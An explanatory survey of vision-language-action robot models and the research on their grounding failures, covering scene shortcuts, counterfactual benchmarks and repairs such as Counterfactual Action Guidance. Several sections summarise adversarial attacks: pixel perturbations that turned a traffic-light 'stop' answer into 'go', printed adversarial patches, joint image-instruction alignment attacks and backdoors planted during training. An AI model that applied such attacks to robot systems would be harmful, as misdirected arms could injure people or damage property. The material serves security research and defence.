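# Cross-modal inconsistency and grounding attacks on vision-language-action robot models

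## What is a vision-language-action model, and what is a grounding attack?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a single neural network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. It is adapted from a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in text, and differs mainly in its output. The image and the instruction sometimes conflict because somebody moved a cup, gave it the wrong name or tampered with the picture. The VLA model then sends the robot's arm to the wrong place, whereas a vision-language model would write a wrong sentence. Cross-modal inconsistency is the general name for such a conflict between the image, the instruction and the model's actions.

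### One control step

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "vision-language-action model" and the basic training method in *RT-2*. They trained two existing Google vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, on web data and robot demonstrations. The demonstrations came from 13 robots that worked in an office kitchen over 17 months. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which a can of Coca-Cola stood on a counter beside framed photographs of celebrities, and the instruction was to move the can to Taylor Swift.

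Each control step starts with a new camera image. Software inserts the instruction into a fixed question about what action the robot should take, then passes the image and text to the network. The network outputs a short string of whole numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The first number is a flag for ending the attempt. The next three encode a shift of the gripper along the x, y and z axes, another three encode rotations, and the last sets how far the gripper opens. The arm moves a few inches, and the loop repeats. The largest RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran in the cloud and completed this loop one to three times a second.

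Brohan and colleagues define the numbers in the model's output as displacements from the gripper's current position, although Understanding AI describes them as coordinates for the gripper to reach. Because the output contains no fixed target, after a wrong shift the next movement starts from the wrong position. A later image may allow a correction, provided that the image is sound.

RT-2 represents an action as text made up of numbers. Each number is an action token, a discrete symbol that stands for a small range of movement along one axis and belongs to the same vocabulary as ordinary words. During a robot task, the software lets the network choose only among valid action tokens, so an error comes out as motion. A chatbot shown a photograph of an empty counter could reply that there is no can on it, but RT-2 cannot give that reply during a robot task. Its closest option is the flag that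 ends the attempt, which the designers meant to signal success.

*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a similar model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 real-robot demonstrations. Its weights are public, so anyone can trace how it turns images into motor commands. The camera image, at 224 × 224 pixels, passes through two vision encoders in parallel. SigLIP's features capture what things are, and DINOv2's capture finer spatial detail. Each encoder produces 256 vectors, one per patch of the image. OpenVLA concatenates the two vectors for each patch, and a small network called the projector maps the result into the space in which the language model, Llama 2, represents words. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes how Llama 2 then takes the projected patches and the words of the instruction as one sequence and turns it into seven action tokens.

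The original OpenVLA uses one image per step and has no memory of earlier images. It also lacks proprioception, the robot's measurement of its own joint positions and gripper state. As a result, no other input to the model could contradict a doctored image.

### Seven numbers and 256 bins

OpenVLA drops RT-2's flag for ending the attempt. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, write the remaining action as

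A = (ΔPx, ΔPy, ΔPz, ΔRx, ΔRy, ΔRz, gripper),

that is, three shifts, three rotations and the gripper state. To turn each of these quantities into a token, OpenVLA takes the range between its 1st and 99th percentile in the training data and divides that range into 256 equal bins. (RT-2 used the full range, which a few outliers can stretch.) The 256 bins then take over the 256 least-used entries in Llama 2's vocabulary.

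Suppose that the x shift can range from −1 to +1 in the controller's units. Each of the 256 bins is then 2/256, or about 0.0078, wide. A shift of 0.30 is 1.30 above the bottom of the range, and 1.30 divided by the bin width is 166.4, so the shift falls into bin 166, counting from 0. To convert the bin number back into a shift, the software takes the middle of the bin, −1 + 166.5 × 2/256, or about 0.3008, which is within 0.001 of the original value.

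Wang and colleagues give a similar bin width, about 0.007, and point out that an attacker who pushes the output into the neighbouring bin hardly changes what the robot does. Bin 20, however, decodes to −0.84, a large shift in the opposite direction. OpenVLA's training loss does not reflect this difference. The model learns by ordinary next-token prediction, so the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, not on how the remaining probability is spread across the other bins.

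### Continuous actions, and the models of late 2026

Producing tokens one at a time is slow. OpenVLA produces about six actions a second on a high-end consumer graphics card, while dexterous work needs closer to 50. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, instead predicts a short sequence of actions at once, called an action chunk. The model takes two or three images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and outputs a chunk of 50 actions, each a set of continuous numbers rather than binned values.

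The method is flow matching, a relative of the diffusion technique behind many image generators. It begins with a chunk of pure random noise. A separate set of weights, the "action expert", computes a direction v in which to change the noisy chunk A, given the observation o, and the chunk takes a small step that way:

A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ · v(A(τ), o), with δ = 0.1.

Ten such steps take τ from 0 to 1 and turn the noise into a usable movement. In training, the researchers blend demonstrated chunks with noise in varying proportions, and the network learns the direction that leads back to the demonstration. At 50 actions a second, one chunk covers a second of motion, and the longer a robot follows a chunk, the later it can use a new image to correct its motion. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* gives OpenVLA continuous output more simply, by replacing the layer that chose tokens with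 a small network. The resulting model, OpenVLA-OFT, also has no action tokens.

An attack that relies on token probabilities cannot be used on these models without changes. But the models still process images and words through a vision-language model, so a mismatch between the two can affect the arm's movements.

The VLA models that companies promote in late 2026 are newer still. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*, Google DeepMind's model controls machines from tabletop arms to humanoids and is available for early access through a waiting list. Alibaba's Qwen-RobotManip was trained on over 38,000 hours of data, according to Zawya's *Entering the physical AI era*, a company press release. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded clothes on industrial arms, although its folding demonstrations came only from much smaller hardware,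 according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). In October, the company opened a hosted service for its latest models, which it announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026); the older π0 and π0.5 are on GitHub. Security researchers need models whose internals they can examine, so they tend to work a generation or two behind the products.

### Grounding, fusion and three kinds of trouble

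Grounding means linking the words of an instruction to the right objects and places in the current image. Suppose a table holds a plate and two identical bowls, one beside a cup and the other on a box. If the instruction is to pick up the bowl beside the cup and place it on the plate, only the phrase "beside the cup" identifies the correct bowl. Fusion means combining image, instruction and robot-state information inside the model before it outputs an action. In OpenVLA, fusion happens in the layers of Llama 2, which process image patches and words in one sequence. One version of OpenVLA-OFT starts fusion earlier, using the instruction to adjust the visual features inside the vision encoders.

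A robot can move well but still be poor at grounding instructions in what it sees. The OpenVLA paper compared two candidates for its base vision-language model, LLaVA and IDEFICS-1. With one object in the scene, the resulting robot policies performed about equally well. With several objects, where the robot had to handle the one named in the instruction, the LLaVA policy's success rate was 35 percentage points higher.

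Inconsistencies can arise by accident, without an attacker. At the table with the two bowls, someone might slide the cup over to the other bowl halfway through the task, or ask for a mug that isn't there. The model might also have learned a shortcut and move toward the spot where the bowl was during training.

An attacker can cause the same result by altering only the image or only the instruction. For example, the attacker could place a printed pattern at the edge of the camera's view, or replace "the bowl beside the cup" with "that one" in the instruction.

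An attack can also target the match between the image and the instruction. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) treat this as a separate category from attacks on text and attacks on images. They measure how similar the model's internal vector for each image patch is to its vector for each word, then look for joint changes to the image and instruction that shift those similarities as far as possible from their original values.

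A grounding attack is a deliberate change to a model's inputs that makes it link the words of an instruction to the wrong object or place. Changing only one input can be enough. Many attacks on VLA models don't affect grounding. For example, a pattern that pushes the arm sideways at every step would do so whatever the instruction was. A robot that neatly carries the wrong bowl to the plate and one that flails in the air have both failed the task, so a count of failures can't separate the two kinds of attack. Attacks that change the model itself are a different problem. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) plants backdoors during training, and *FlipVLA* (2026) creates them through memory faults.

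### What the attacker can reach

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and gradients and use them to calculate which change to the input would affect the output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can see at most the model's outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the attack with white-box access to one model and then uses it on another.

Attackers change the image in two main ways. A norm-bounded perturbation alters many pixels, each by less than a fixed limit, so that people do not notice. It requires control over the camera feed. An adversarial patch is a small region, digital or printed, that the attacker optimises with little regard for how odd it looks. A printed patch only has to be placed in the scene, though NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* warns that simple patches tend to fail when placement or lighting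 shifts.

NVIDIA's main example shows that a vision-language model and a robot differ little in this respect. PaliGemma 2, a later version of the model on which π0 builds, answers "stop" when shown a photograph of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. Slight changes to the pixels, made with white-box access to the model, changed the answer to "go". A further attempt produced "eject", a word the designers of such a system might never have considered. Restricting the output to action tokens would rule out "eject" but leave every movement in the robot's range available.

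Outsiders cannot run white-box attacks on RT-2 because Google has not released the weights. OpenVLA's developers compared their model with RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter version trained on data from many kinds of robot, through an interface that Google DeepMind opened to them, but they could not retrain it. Someone with similar access could run black-box tests. There appears to be no published attack on RT-2 itself. Wang and colleagues attacked four variants of OpenVLA, and Yan and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned OpenVLA.

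Applying these results to RT-2 therefore relies on its similarity to OpenVLA. Both are built around a vision-language model and represent actions as tokens, using 256 bins. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, because the models were trained differently. RT-2 continued to train on web data while it learned to control robots, whereas OpenVLA learned to do so from robot data alone. RT-2-X also did better than OpenVLA with objects and concepts absent from the robot data. Training on web data might make RT-2 harder to mislead about what a word refers to, but nobody has shown whether it does.

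### LIBERO, BridgeData V2 and failure without an attack

Most of the numbers in this field come from LIBERO, a simulator that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study how robots learn one task after another, not to study security. It has 130 tasks with written instructions, 50 human demonstrations for each, and an automatic check of whether the robot has reached the goal. VLA researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks. The table gives OpenVLA's failure rate on each suite after fine-tuning, with no attack.

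| Suite | What differs from task to task | Failure rate, no attack (simulation) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where the target bowl stands; a second, identical bowl stands elsewhere | 15.3% |
| Object | Which object the robot must pick up and place | 11.6% |
| Goal | What to do, with the same objects in the same places | 20.8% |
| Long | Objects, layouts and goals, over longer tasks | 46.3% |
| Mean | | 23.5% |

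A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first image to success or timeout. The failure rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot does not complete the task. Many papers call this the attack success rate, which is misleading because fine-tuned OpenVLA fails in nearly one in four rollouts even without an attack.

The table's figures are calculated from the success rates in *OpenVLA*, where the developers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each suite and ran 1,500 attempts per suite. Wang and colleagues use the same figures as their baseline. If 60% of rollouts on Object fail under an attack, and the attack never makes a rollout succeed that would otherwise have failed, then it has ruined (60 − 11.6)/88.4, or about 55%, of the rollouts that would have succeeded. Under the same assumption, a 60% failure rate on Long means the attack has ruined about 26% of them.

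The attacker's skill may not account for all of the rise above the baseline, either. When Wang and colleagues pasted a patch of random noise into the image as a control, the mean failure rate rose from 23.5% to 28.3%. Most of the increase came from Spatial, where the rate rose from 15.3% to 28.8%.

Researchers often use BridgeData V2 for real-world images. The dataset (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023) contains 60,096 trajectories recorded with a low-cost WidowX arm in 24 environments, many of them toy kitchens, and covers 13 skills such as pushing, stacking and folding. On eight tasks of this kind with a real arm, OpenVLA's average success rate was 76.3% over 80 rollouts, about the same as in the simulator. Wang and colleagues optimise patches on BridgeData V2 images in a setting they call "physical", which can be confusing because the failure rates they tabulate for it come from LIBERO.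 They report their trials on a real robot separately.

Walke and colleagues deliberately recorded many possible tasks in each scene, so that a policy would need the instruction, not just the image, to identify the task. In LIBERO-Spatial, by contrast, the layout changes along with the instruction, so a model might pick the right bowl from the image alone. A 15.3% failure rate on that suite is therefore consistent with a model that grounds instructions well or one that barely uses them.

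## Do these models follow the instruction or the scene?

One way to test whether a model uses its instructions is to delete them and rerun the LIBERO tasks. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Vision Overrides Language* with OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5, a successor to π0, on data from outside robotics as well as robot data. The table gives success rates in simulation.

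| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Mean, no instruction | Mean, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 97.1% |
| π0.5 | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% | 96.9% |
| π0 | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 94.2% |

The ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share one starting scene, so a policy that always performed the same task would succeed in 10% of rollouts. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found that OpenVLA-OFT does roughly this when it has no readable instruction, performing a default task of either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on the stove. In the other three suites, the arrangement of objects changes with the task, so the first image is enough to identify the task. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well without the instruction (98.2%) as with it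 (98.4%).

π0's low score does not prove that π0 relies on the meaning of the words. An empty instruction is an unfamiliar input, and the model may fail partly for that reason. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), every instruction became a generic command such as "do something", which carries no information about the task. π0 then completed 26.25% of LIBERO tasks and π0.5 completed 46.9%, with LIBERO-Goal at 2.2% and 10.8%.

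Training a model without instructions from the start avoids the problem of unfamiliar input. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LangForce* on 24 tabletop tasks in RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator. Their vision-only model succeeded in 44.6% of rollouts, compared with 47.8% for the same architecture trained with instructions. On LIBERO, a vision-only model reached 90.2% on Spatial, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long, but 9.8% on Goal, where the model trained with instructions reached 97.4%. These figures measure how much of the task a model can infer from the images alone, which is nearly all of it outside LIBERO-Goal.

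More varied data did not entirely remove the effect. When Lian and colleagues trained on real-robot recordings from two datasets, BridgeData V2 and Fractal, the vision-only model reached a training loss of 0.13, against 0.08 for the model that also received instructions. They call the two losses comparable, but the vision-only loss is about 60% higher. The vision-only model almost never succeeded in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training images.

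### LIBERO-CF: new instructions in familiar scenes

Deleting the instruction shows that the scene is often sufficient. It cannot show which of the two prevails when they disagree, because an empty instruction disagrees with nothing. For that purpose Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual"), which keeps LIBERO's scenes and assigns each of them a different task that the robot could carry out there. It has four suites:

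- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) targets objects that were only background in training.
- CF-Object (10 tasks) names a different object from the usual one.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) sets longer tasks with new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) adds objects that the model never saw during fine-tuning.

The grounding rate is the share of rollouts in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, whether or not the robot finishes the task. The benchmark also records how often the robot completes the task paired with the scene in training. Each task gets 50 simulated rollouts, and the table averages the four suites. X-VLA is a smaller model, with 0.9 billion parameters.

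| Model | Grounding rate | Completes the instructed task | Completes the old training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT, which completes 97.1% of the standard tasks, completes almost none of these. In nearly four rollouts out of five it competently carries out the wrong task. This behaviour is the scene shortcut: carrying out the task usually seen in a scene whatever the instruction says. (Fang and colleagues call it a vision shortcut.)

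The averages combine very different results across suites. π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of rollouts on CF-Spatial but only 6.0% on CF-Object. Grasp positions also show that both the instruction and the scene influence the model. Across 50 trials with a familiar instruction, π0.5's grasps clustered tightly on the training object. With a new instruction, they spread between that object and the named one, and with no instruction, they were mostly on the training object.

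A low success rate could mean that the robot lacks the skill to handle the new target. To check this, Fang and colleagues removed the old training object from the CF-Spatial scenes and left the instructions unchanged. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, the grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and the success rate from 20.0% to 40.0%. The models could therefore already perform many of the movements, but the familiar object had diverted them from the target. A less crowded table may account for some of the gain. Missing skill or poor grounding still explains some of the failures, since 60% of rollouts failed even with the object removed.

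### Why training favours the scene

Fang and colleagues describe the problem with Bayes' rule. For an action a, an image o and an instruction l,

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o).

The first factor is the probability of the action given the image alone. The second measures how well the instruction fits that action in that scene. The formula is a way to think about the policy, since none of the tested models computes the two factors separately.

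Suppose a scene contains a bowl and a bottle, 98% of the demonstrations reached for the bowl, and the instruction names the bottle. If the model has learned a strong link between words and actions, the second factor might be 0.9 for reaching toward the bottle and 0.01 for reaching toward the bowl. The products are then 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 and 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098, which gives the bottle a probability of about 65%. If the link is weaker and the second factor is 0.6 for the bottle and 0.3 for the bowl, the products are 0.012 and 0.294, and the bottle's probability drops to about 4%.

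Narrow robot data push both factors the wrong way. A scene might allow a dozen tasks, but people usually record demonstrations of only one or two. The first factor then becomes lopsided, and training gives the model little reason to strengthen the second. Lian and colleagues express this in terms of information:

I(a; l | o) ≤ H(l | o).

The left-hand side is how much the instruction can improve the prediction of the action, and the right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. With ten equally common tasks in one scene, that uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, at the start. If each scene has only one task, it is zero, so the instruction can't improve the prediction.

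*APT* (2026) applies the same inequality to training loss. If the remaining uncertainty is at most ε, the best policy without instructions has a loss at most ε higher than the best policy with them, so when ε is small, training barely penalises a model for ignoring the instruction. The paper adds that gradient descent from a freshly initialised action module tends toward the vision-only policy because it is simpler.

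Fang and colleagues suggest another cause in the models themselves. An instruction usually takes up dozens of tokens and the images hundreds or thousands, so the model could give the words too little weight. This imbalance probably matters less than the data. OpenVLA-OFT has about the same ratio of image to word tokens in every LIBERO suite, yet its dependence on the instruction varies greatly between suites.

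### Swapping the instruction

Xie and Alanwar measured that variation with a method from the psychology of perception, in which two cues conflict and the response shows how much each one counts. They kept the starting state of a LIBERO scene fixed and replaced the instruction with one for another task that was possible in that scene. The simulator checked which task, if any, the robot completed. They also degraded the instruction in steps, from a paraphrase through missing words to random letters and an empty string. They ran 21,350 simulated rollouts with OpenVLA-OFT and another 5,400 with π0.5.

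On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT carried out the swapped instruction in 97% of rollouts, and still did so in 67% after the experimenters deleted 30% of the words. On LIBERO-Object, the same architecture carried out the swapped instruction in 0% to 1% of rollouts and the scene's usual task in 97% to 100%, although the object named in the instruction was in plain view. The contrast persisted when a single policy trained on all four suites replaced the copies fine-tuned separately for each suite. That policy carried out the swapped instruction in 98% of rollouts on LIBERO-Goal and 0% on LIBERO-Object.

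OpenVLA-OFT can therefore use instructions, and does so when nothing else identifies the task. On LIBERO-Object, the instruction has almost no effect on this policy, so a low failure rate when an attacker rewrites the instruction is not evidence of robustness.

π0.5 also carried out 97% of the swapped instructions on Goal. On Object it completed the instructed task in 28% of rollouts, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. Its training did not eliminate the influence of the instruction, but the conflict often left the robot with no completed task at all. Part of the reason may be the instruction shortcut, going to the place where the named object stood in training, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found in the π models.

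Redundancy alone does not seem to make a model ignore the instruction. Xie and Alanwar tried to create a scene shortcut by fine-tuning OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a small coloured square in the corner of every training image, one colour per task, so that the image identified the task. The policy still carried out 92% of swapped instructions, against 93% for a control without squares. Changing or removing the square made hardly any difference.

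Their explanation is that OpenVLA's pretraining had already taught it to link instructions to actions, and this link fitted the data, so the model did not need to learn the squares. In LIBERO-Object, the model may have learned to use the layout first, because the vision encoder represents it from the outset. The information argument shows that a model can ignore the instruction with little penalty, but not that it will. Because the experiment failed, the causal claim rests mainly on a comparison of three suites.

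### A word can trigger a movement without grounding

A robot can also respond to the words of an instruction without connecting them to what is in front of it. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces BeTTER, a simulated benchmark with a coffee-making task that tests for this failure. The robot has to grasp one of two objects, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The instruction identifies the object either by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). Training covers all the objects and locations, but the test combines instructions and layouts in pairings the model has not seen.

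| Model | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.6 scored perfectly on position instructions but only 5% on colour instructions. That 5% is far below chance, so the colour words must have had an effect. In training the red object was at the bottom, and the model apparently learned "red" as a cue to move down. When the red object was at the top, the arm still moved down. The perfect score on positions is weaker evidence of grounding than it seems, because "top" calls for an upward movement in either layout.

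Being-H0.5 tended to grasp the upper object regardless of the instruction, which is closer to using the scene as a shortcut. π0.5 often stopped early. The paper's hypothesis is that the instruction's wording and the image had opposite effects on the predicted motion and cancelled each other out.

Another BeTTER task concerns the order of actions. The models were trained to pack a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink, and they succeeded in 40% to 75% of rollouts on these sequences. When the instruction was a new sequence, fries and then a drink, they succeeded in 0% to 15%. They tended to reach for the burger, which came first in every demonstration.

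### Counterfactual Action Guidance

Fang and colleagues propose a repair that leaves the original model's weights alone. Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG) predicts the action twice, once with the instruction and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

a_CAG = a_uncond + ω · (a_cond − a_uncond).

Here a_cond is the prediction with the instruction, a_uncond is the prediction from the images alone, and ω sets the strength. At ω = 1 the formula returns the model's ordinary action.

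Suppose the familiar bowl is on the robot's right and the bottle is on its left, with rightward movement positive. From the images alone, the model predicts a shift of +0.40. The instruction to pick up the bottle reduces this to +0.10, which still takes the arm toward the bowl. With ω = 1.5, CAG gives 0.40 + 1.5 × (0.10 − 0.40) = −0.05, and the arm starts to move left. With ω = 3, it gives −0.50. If the instruction had made no difference, both predictions would be +0.40 and so would the result for any ω, because CAG only amplifies influence the instruction already has.

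Stronger guidance weakens the scene shortcut but makes the movements less accurate. The researchers settled on a guidance scale of 1.5 for the π models and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT. The prediction without an instruction can come from the same model with the text removed, or from a separate model trained on images and actions only, which generally works better. Training one model with the text randomly dropped, the usual method in image generation, reduced π0.5's success on CF-Spatial from 24.4% to 3.7%.

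CAG with a separate vision-only model raised π0.5's grounding rate on LIBERO-CF from 30.8% to 46.3% and its success rate from 13.2% to 21.7%. The share of rollouts in which π0.5 completed the old training task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%, but it still completed that task more often than the instructed one. For OpenVLA-OFT, completion of the old task fell from 78.6% to 41.0%, but success on the new instructions rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%. CAG mostly replaced this model's wrong task with no completed task, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the arm does in the meantime.

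Fang and colleagues also tested CAG on a real Franka arm with π0.5. They fine-tuned the model on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and at most one demonstration of each alternative task. CAG raised the average grounding rate by 9.4 percentage points and success by 17.2. They ran ten trials per instruction, and the results varied widely between scenes. Without CAG, π0.5 went for the right can in 19 of 20 trials when the instruction named Sprite or Fanta instead of Coke. In a scene with three identical cups in a row, it was told to take the left cup but took the familiar middle one in eight of ten trials, and CAG reduced this only to seven. In another scene, the demonstrations put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When the instruction asked only for the apple, π0.5 added the banana in eight of ten trials.

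The second prediction lengthens the computation for each action chunk from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and a separate vision-only model nearly doubles the memory needed. Zhang and colleagues tested the version without a separate model on π0.5 in simulation. Success on three LIBERO-CF suites rose from 12.3% to 17.9%, but success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%. That loss would be hard to accept in a robot that mostly does familiar work.

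CAG can also amplify an instruction's effect on the robot when that effect is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues moved a can of alphabet soup to a new place, plain π0.5 closed its gripper on the can first in 21 of 50 rollouts. With CAG, that number dropped to five, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter now in the soup's old position.

### Repairs during training

LangForce addresses the same problem during training. Lian and colleagues train a vision-only prediction p(a | o) alongside the full policy π(a | o, l) and reward the model for increasing log π(a | o, l) − log p(a | o). The reward is high for actions that are likely given the image and instruction together but unlikely given the image alone. Only the full policy runs on the robot, so the method adds no delay. In simulation, success rose from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. On a real arm that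 had to pick the named vegetable, successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120 trials. With a single block of a colour absent from training, they rose from 2 to 9 out of 30, so new words remain difficult.

Another approach is to train the model on examples that keep the scene but change the instruction. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, do this without new recordings. If the demonstrations show a yellow cube being put on a yellow plate and a green cube on a green plate, their method pairs the existing images with an instruction such as "put the yellow cube on the green plate". No demonstration contains the right action for that pair, so the method takes its training signal from other recordings of the skill the robot needs at that moment. They report higher success on these new combinations in two simulated benchmarks and on a real robot.

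A few real demonstrations may also help a lot. Fang and colleagues tested π0.5 on putting a cup in a basket, a task that competed with a dominant one in the same scene. It succeeded in 0 of 10 trials with no demonstrations, 2 of 10 with one demonstration, and 8 of 10 with two. For the left-hand cup the numbers were 0, 1 and 4, and CAG raised the 4 to 8. But for the right-hand cup, the second demonstration brought no gain.

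Newer models trained on more varied data rely less on the scene shortcut. *π0.7* (2026) describes tests on real robots that were designed to contradict the training data. In one, the robot was told to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin, the reverse of what the table-clearing demonstrations always showed. π0.7 did significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6. In a similar test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on moving food the other way. For this task, π0.7 needed both the instruction and pictures of intermediate goals, which a separate image-generating model produced from the text.

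## Where in the model is a conflict between image and instruction decided?

Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG) amplifies the instruction's influence on π0.5, yet it made the arm less likely to find a can of soup that had been moved. The instruction named the soup correctly, so part of its influence must have steered the arm in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues found two routes from instruction to action inside π0.5 that have opposite effects once an object has moved.

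Both routes run through attention, the operation by which tokens in the network exchange information. Each token i has a query vector q, and each token j has a key vector k and a value vector. The weight that token i gives to token j is

w(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d),

where d is the length of the vectors. The weights add up to 1, and token i receives the weighted sum of the value vectors. This happens in every layer, in several parallel "heads". Researchers can mask a connection, which sets its weight to zero and leaves the others in place.

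In π0.5, image tokens and instruction tokens attend to each other, and the action tokens, which become the robot's movement, attend to both. An instruction to pick up the butter can therefore influence the movement in two ways. In the grounding pathway, image tokens attend to the word "butter", and the action tokens then attend to those image tokens. In the direct pathway, the action tokens attend to the instruction tokens.

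### Moving the object, or naming another one

Standard LIBERO tests move objects so little from their training positions that a person would hardly notice. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, moved them further. In simulation, success fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0 once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual position, and for π0.5 at around 0.4. The arm tended to go to the old position, and its gripper still closed when the researchers had removed the object.

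That behaviour has two possible explanations, because the old position is both where the scene's usual task takes place and where the named object stood in training. Zhang and colleagues separated them with two tests on five LIBERO-Object tasks, recording where the gripper first closed. One test swaps the named object with another and keeps the instruction. The other keeps the scene but names a different object, one that is not standing where it stood in its own training demonstrations. The arm then has three possible destinations:

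- the place of the scene's usual task, which indicates the scene shortcut;
- the place where the newly named object stood in training, which indicates the instruction shortcut;
- the named object itself, which indicates grounding.

The table gives the share of simulated rollouts in which the gripper first closed at each place. SmolVLA and TurboVLA are small models built for speed, and π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs action tokens.

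| Model | Object moved: closes on it | Object moved: closes at its old place | New object named: scene's usual place | New object named: its training place | New object named: the object itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 100% | 83.5% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 0% | 99.5% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
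| π0.5 | 21% | 60.5% | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

Five of the models look alike in the first test, but the second shows that they fail for different reasons. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA follow the scene, as SmolVLA usually does. The π models respond to the new name but go to the place associated with it in training. Xie and Alanwar found a matching difference when they made the instructions on LIBERO-Object unreadable. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 97% to 100% of rollouts, whereas π0.5's success rate fell to between 62% and 72%.

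A model taking the instruction shortcut still uses vision to adjust its movement, rather than blindly replaying stored coordinates. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) labelled 381 simulated rollouts of π0.5 with altered scenes or instructions, and 69% followed a familiar behaviour. In nine of them, the researchers had swapped two objects and also shifted them slightly. Each time, the arm went for the wrong object, the one now near the target's original position, and vision corrected the last few centimetres of the movement to account for the shift.

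### Attention can find an object that the arm misses

Zhang and colleagues tested whether robot training had destroyed the π models' ability to locate a named object, which could explain their errors. They measured attention from the tokens of an object's name to the image patches showing that object after it had moved. In π0.5, those patches received 6.4 times the image average, compared with 1.3 times when the instruction named something else. In π0, the figure was 0.8, so the name did not single out the object.

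The difference between π0 and π0.5 arose before either model was trained on LIBERO. PaliGemma, the vision-language model both are built on, directs attention to the moved object. The general-purpose version of π0.5 still does this after robot training, but the general-purpose version of π0 does not. OpenVLA seems to have lost a similar focus. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) describes its attention as diffuse and often on background or distractor objects.

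So π0 may not know where the moved object is. In π0.5 the information is present, and the arm still usually goes elsewhere.

### Cutting one pathway at a time

To find out whether π0.5 uses that information, Zhang and colleagues masked each pathway separately and reran the swapped-object test. Masking the grounding pathway would make no difference if the model did not use it, and masking the direct pathway would help if that pathway worked against grounding.

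They also used a stricter count that excludes reaches in two of the five tasks. In those two, the moved object stands where another task's object stood in training, so a model could reach it by a shortcut. The rollouts from those tasks still count toward the total, so the best possible result is 120 of 200.

| Pathway masked in π0.5 | Closes on the moved object | Closes at its old place | Task completed |
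|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 of 200 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 of 200 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 of 200 | 86 | 8 |

(Completed tasks include the two tasks left out of the count of reaches, which is why 81 exceeds 64.)

Masking the grounding pathway eliminated all reaches to the moved object, while masking the direct pathway more than doubled them. A repeat with 250 rollouts per condition gave 35 reaches with no masking, 0 with the grounding pathway masked and 71 with the direct pathway masked. π0.5 therefore uses its visual grounding, but the direct pathway often overrides it.

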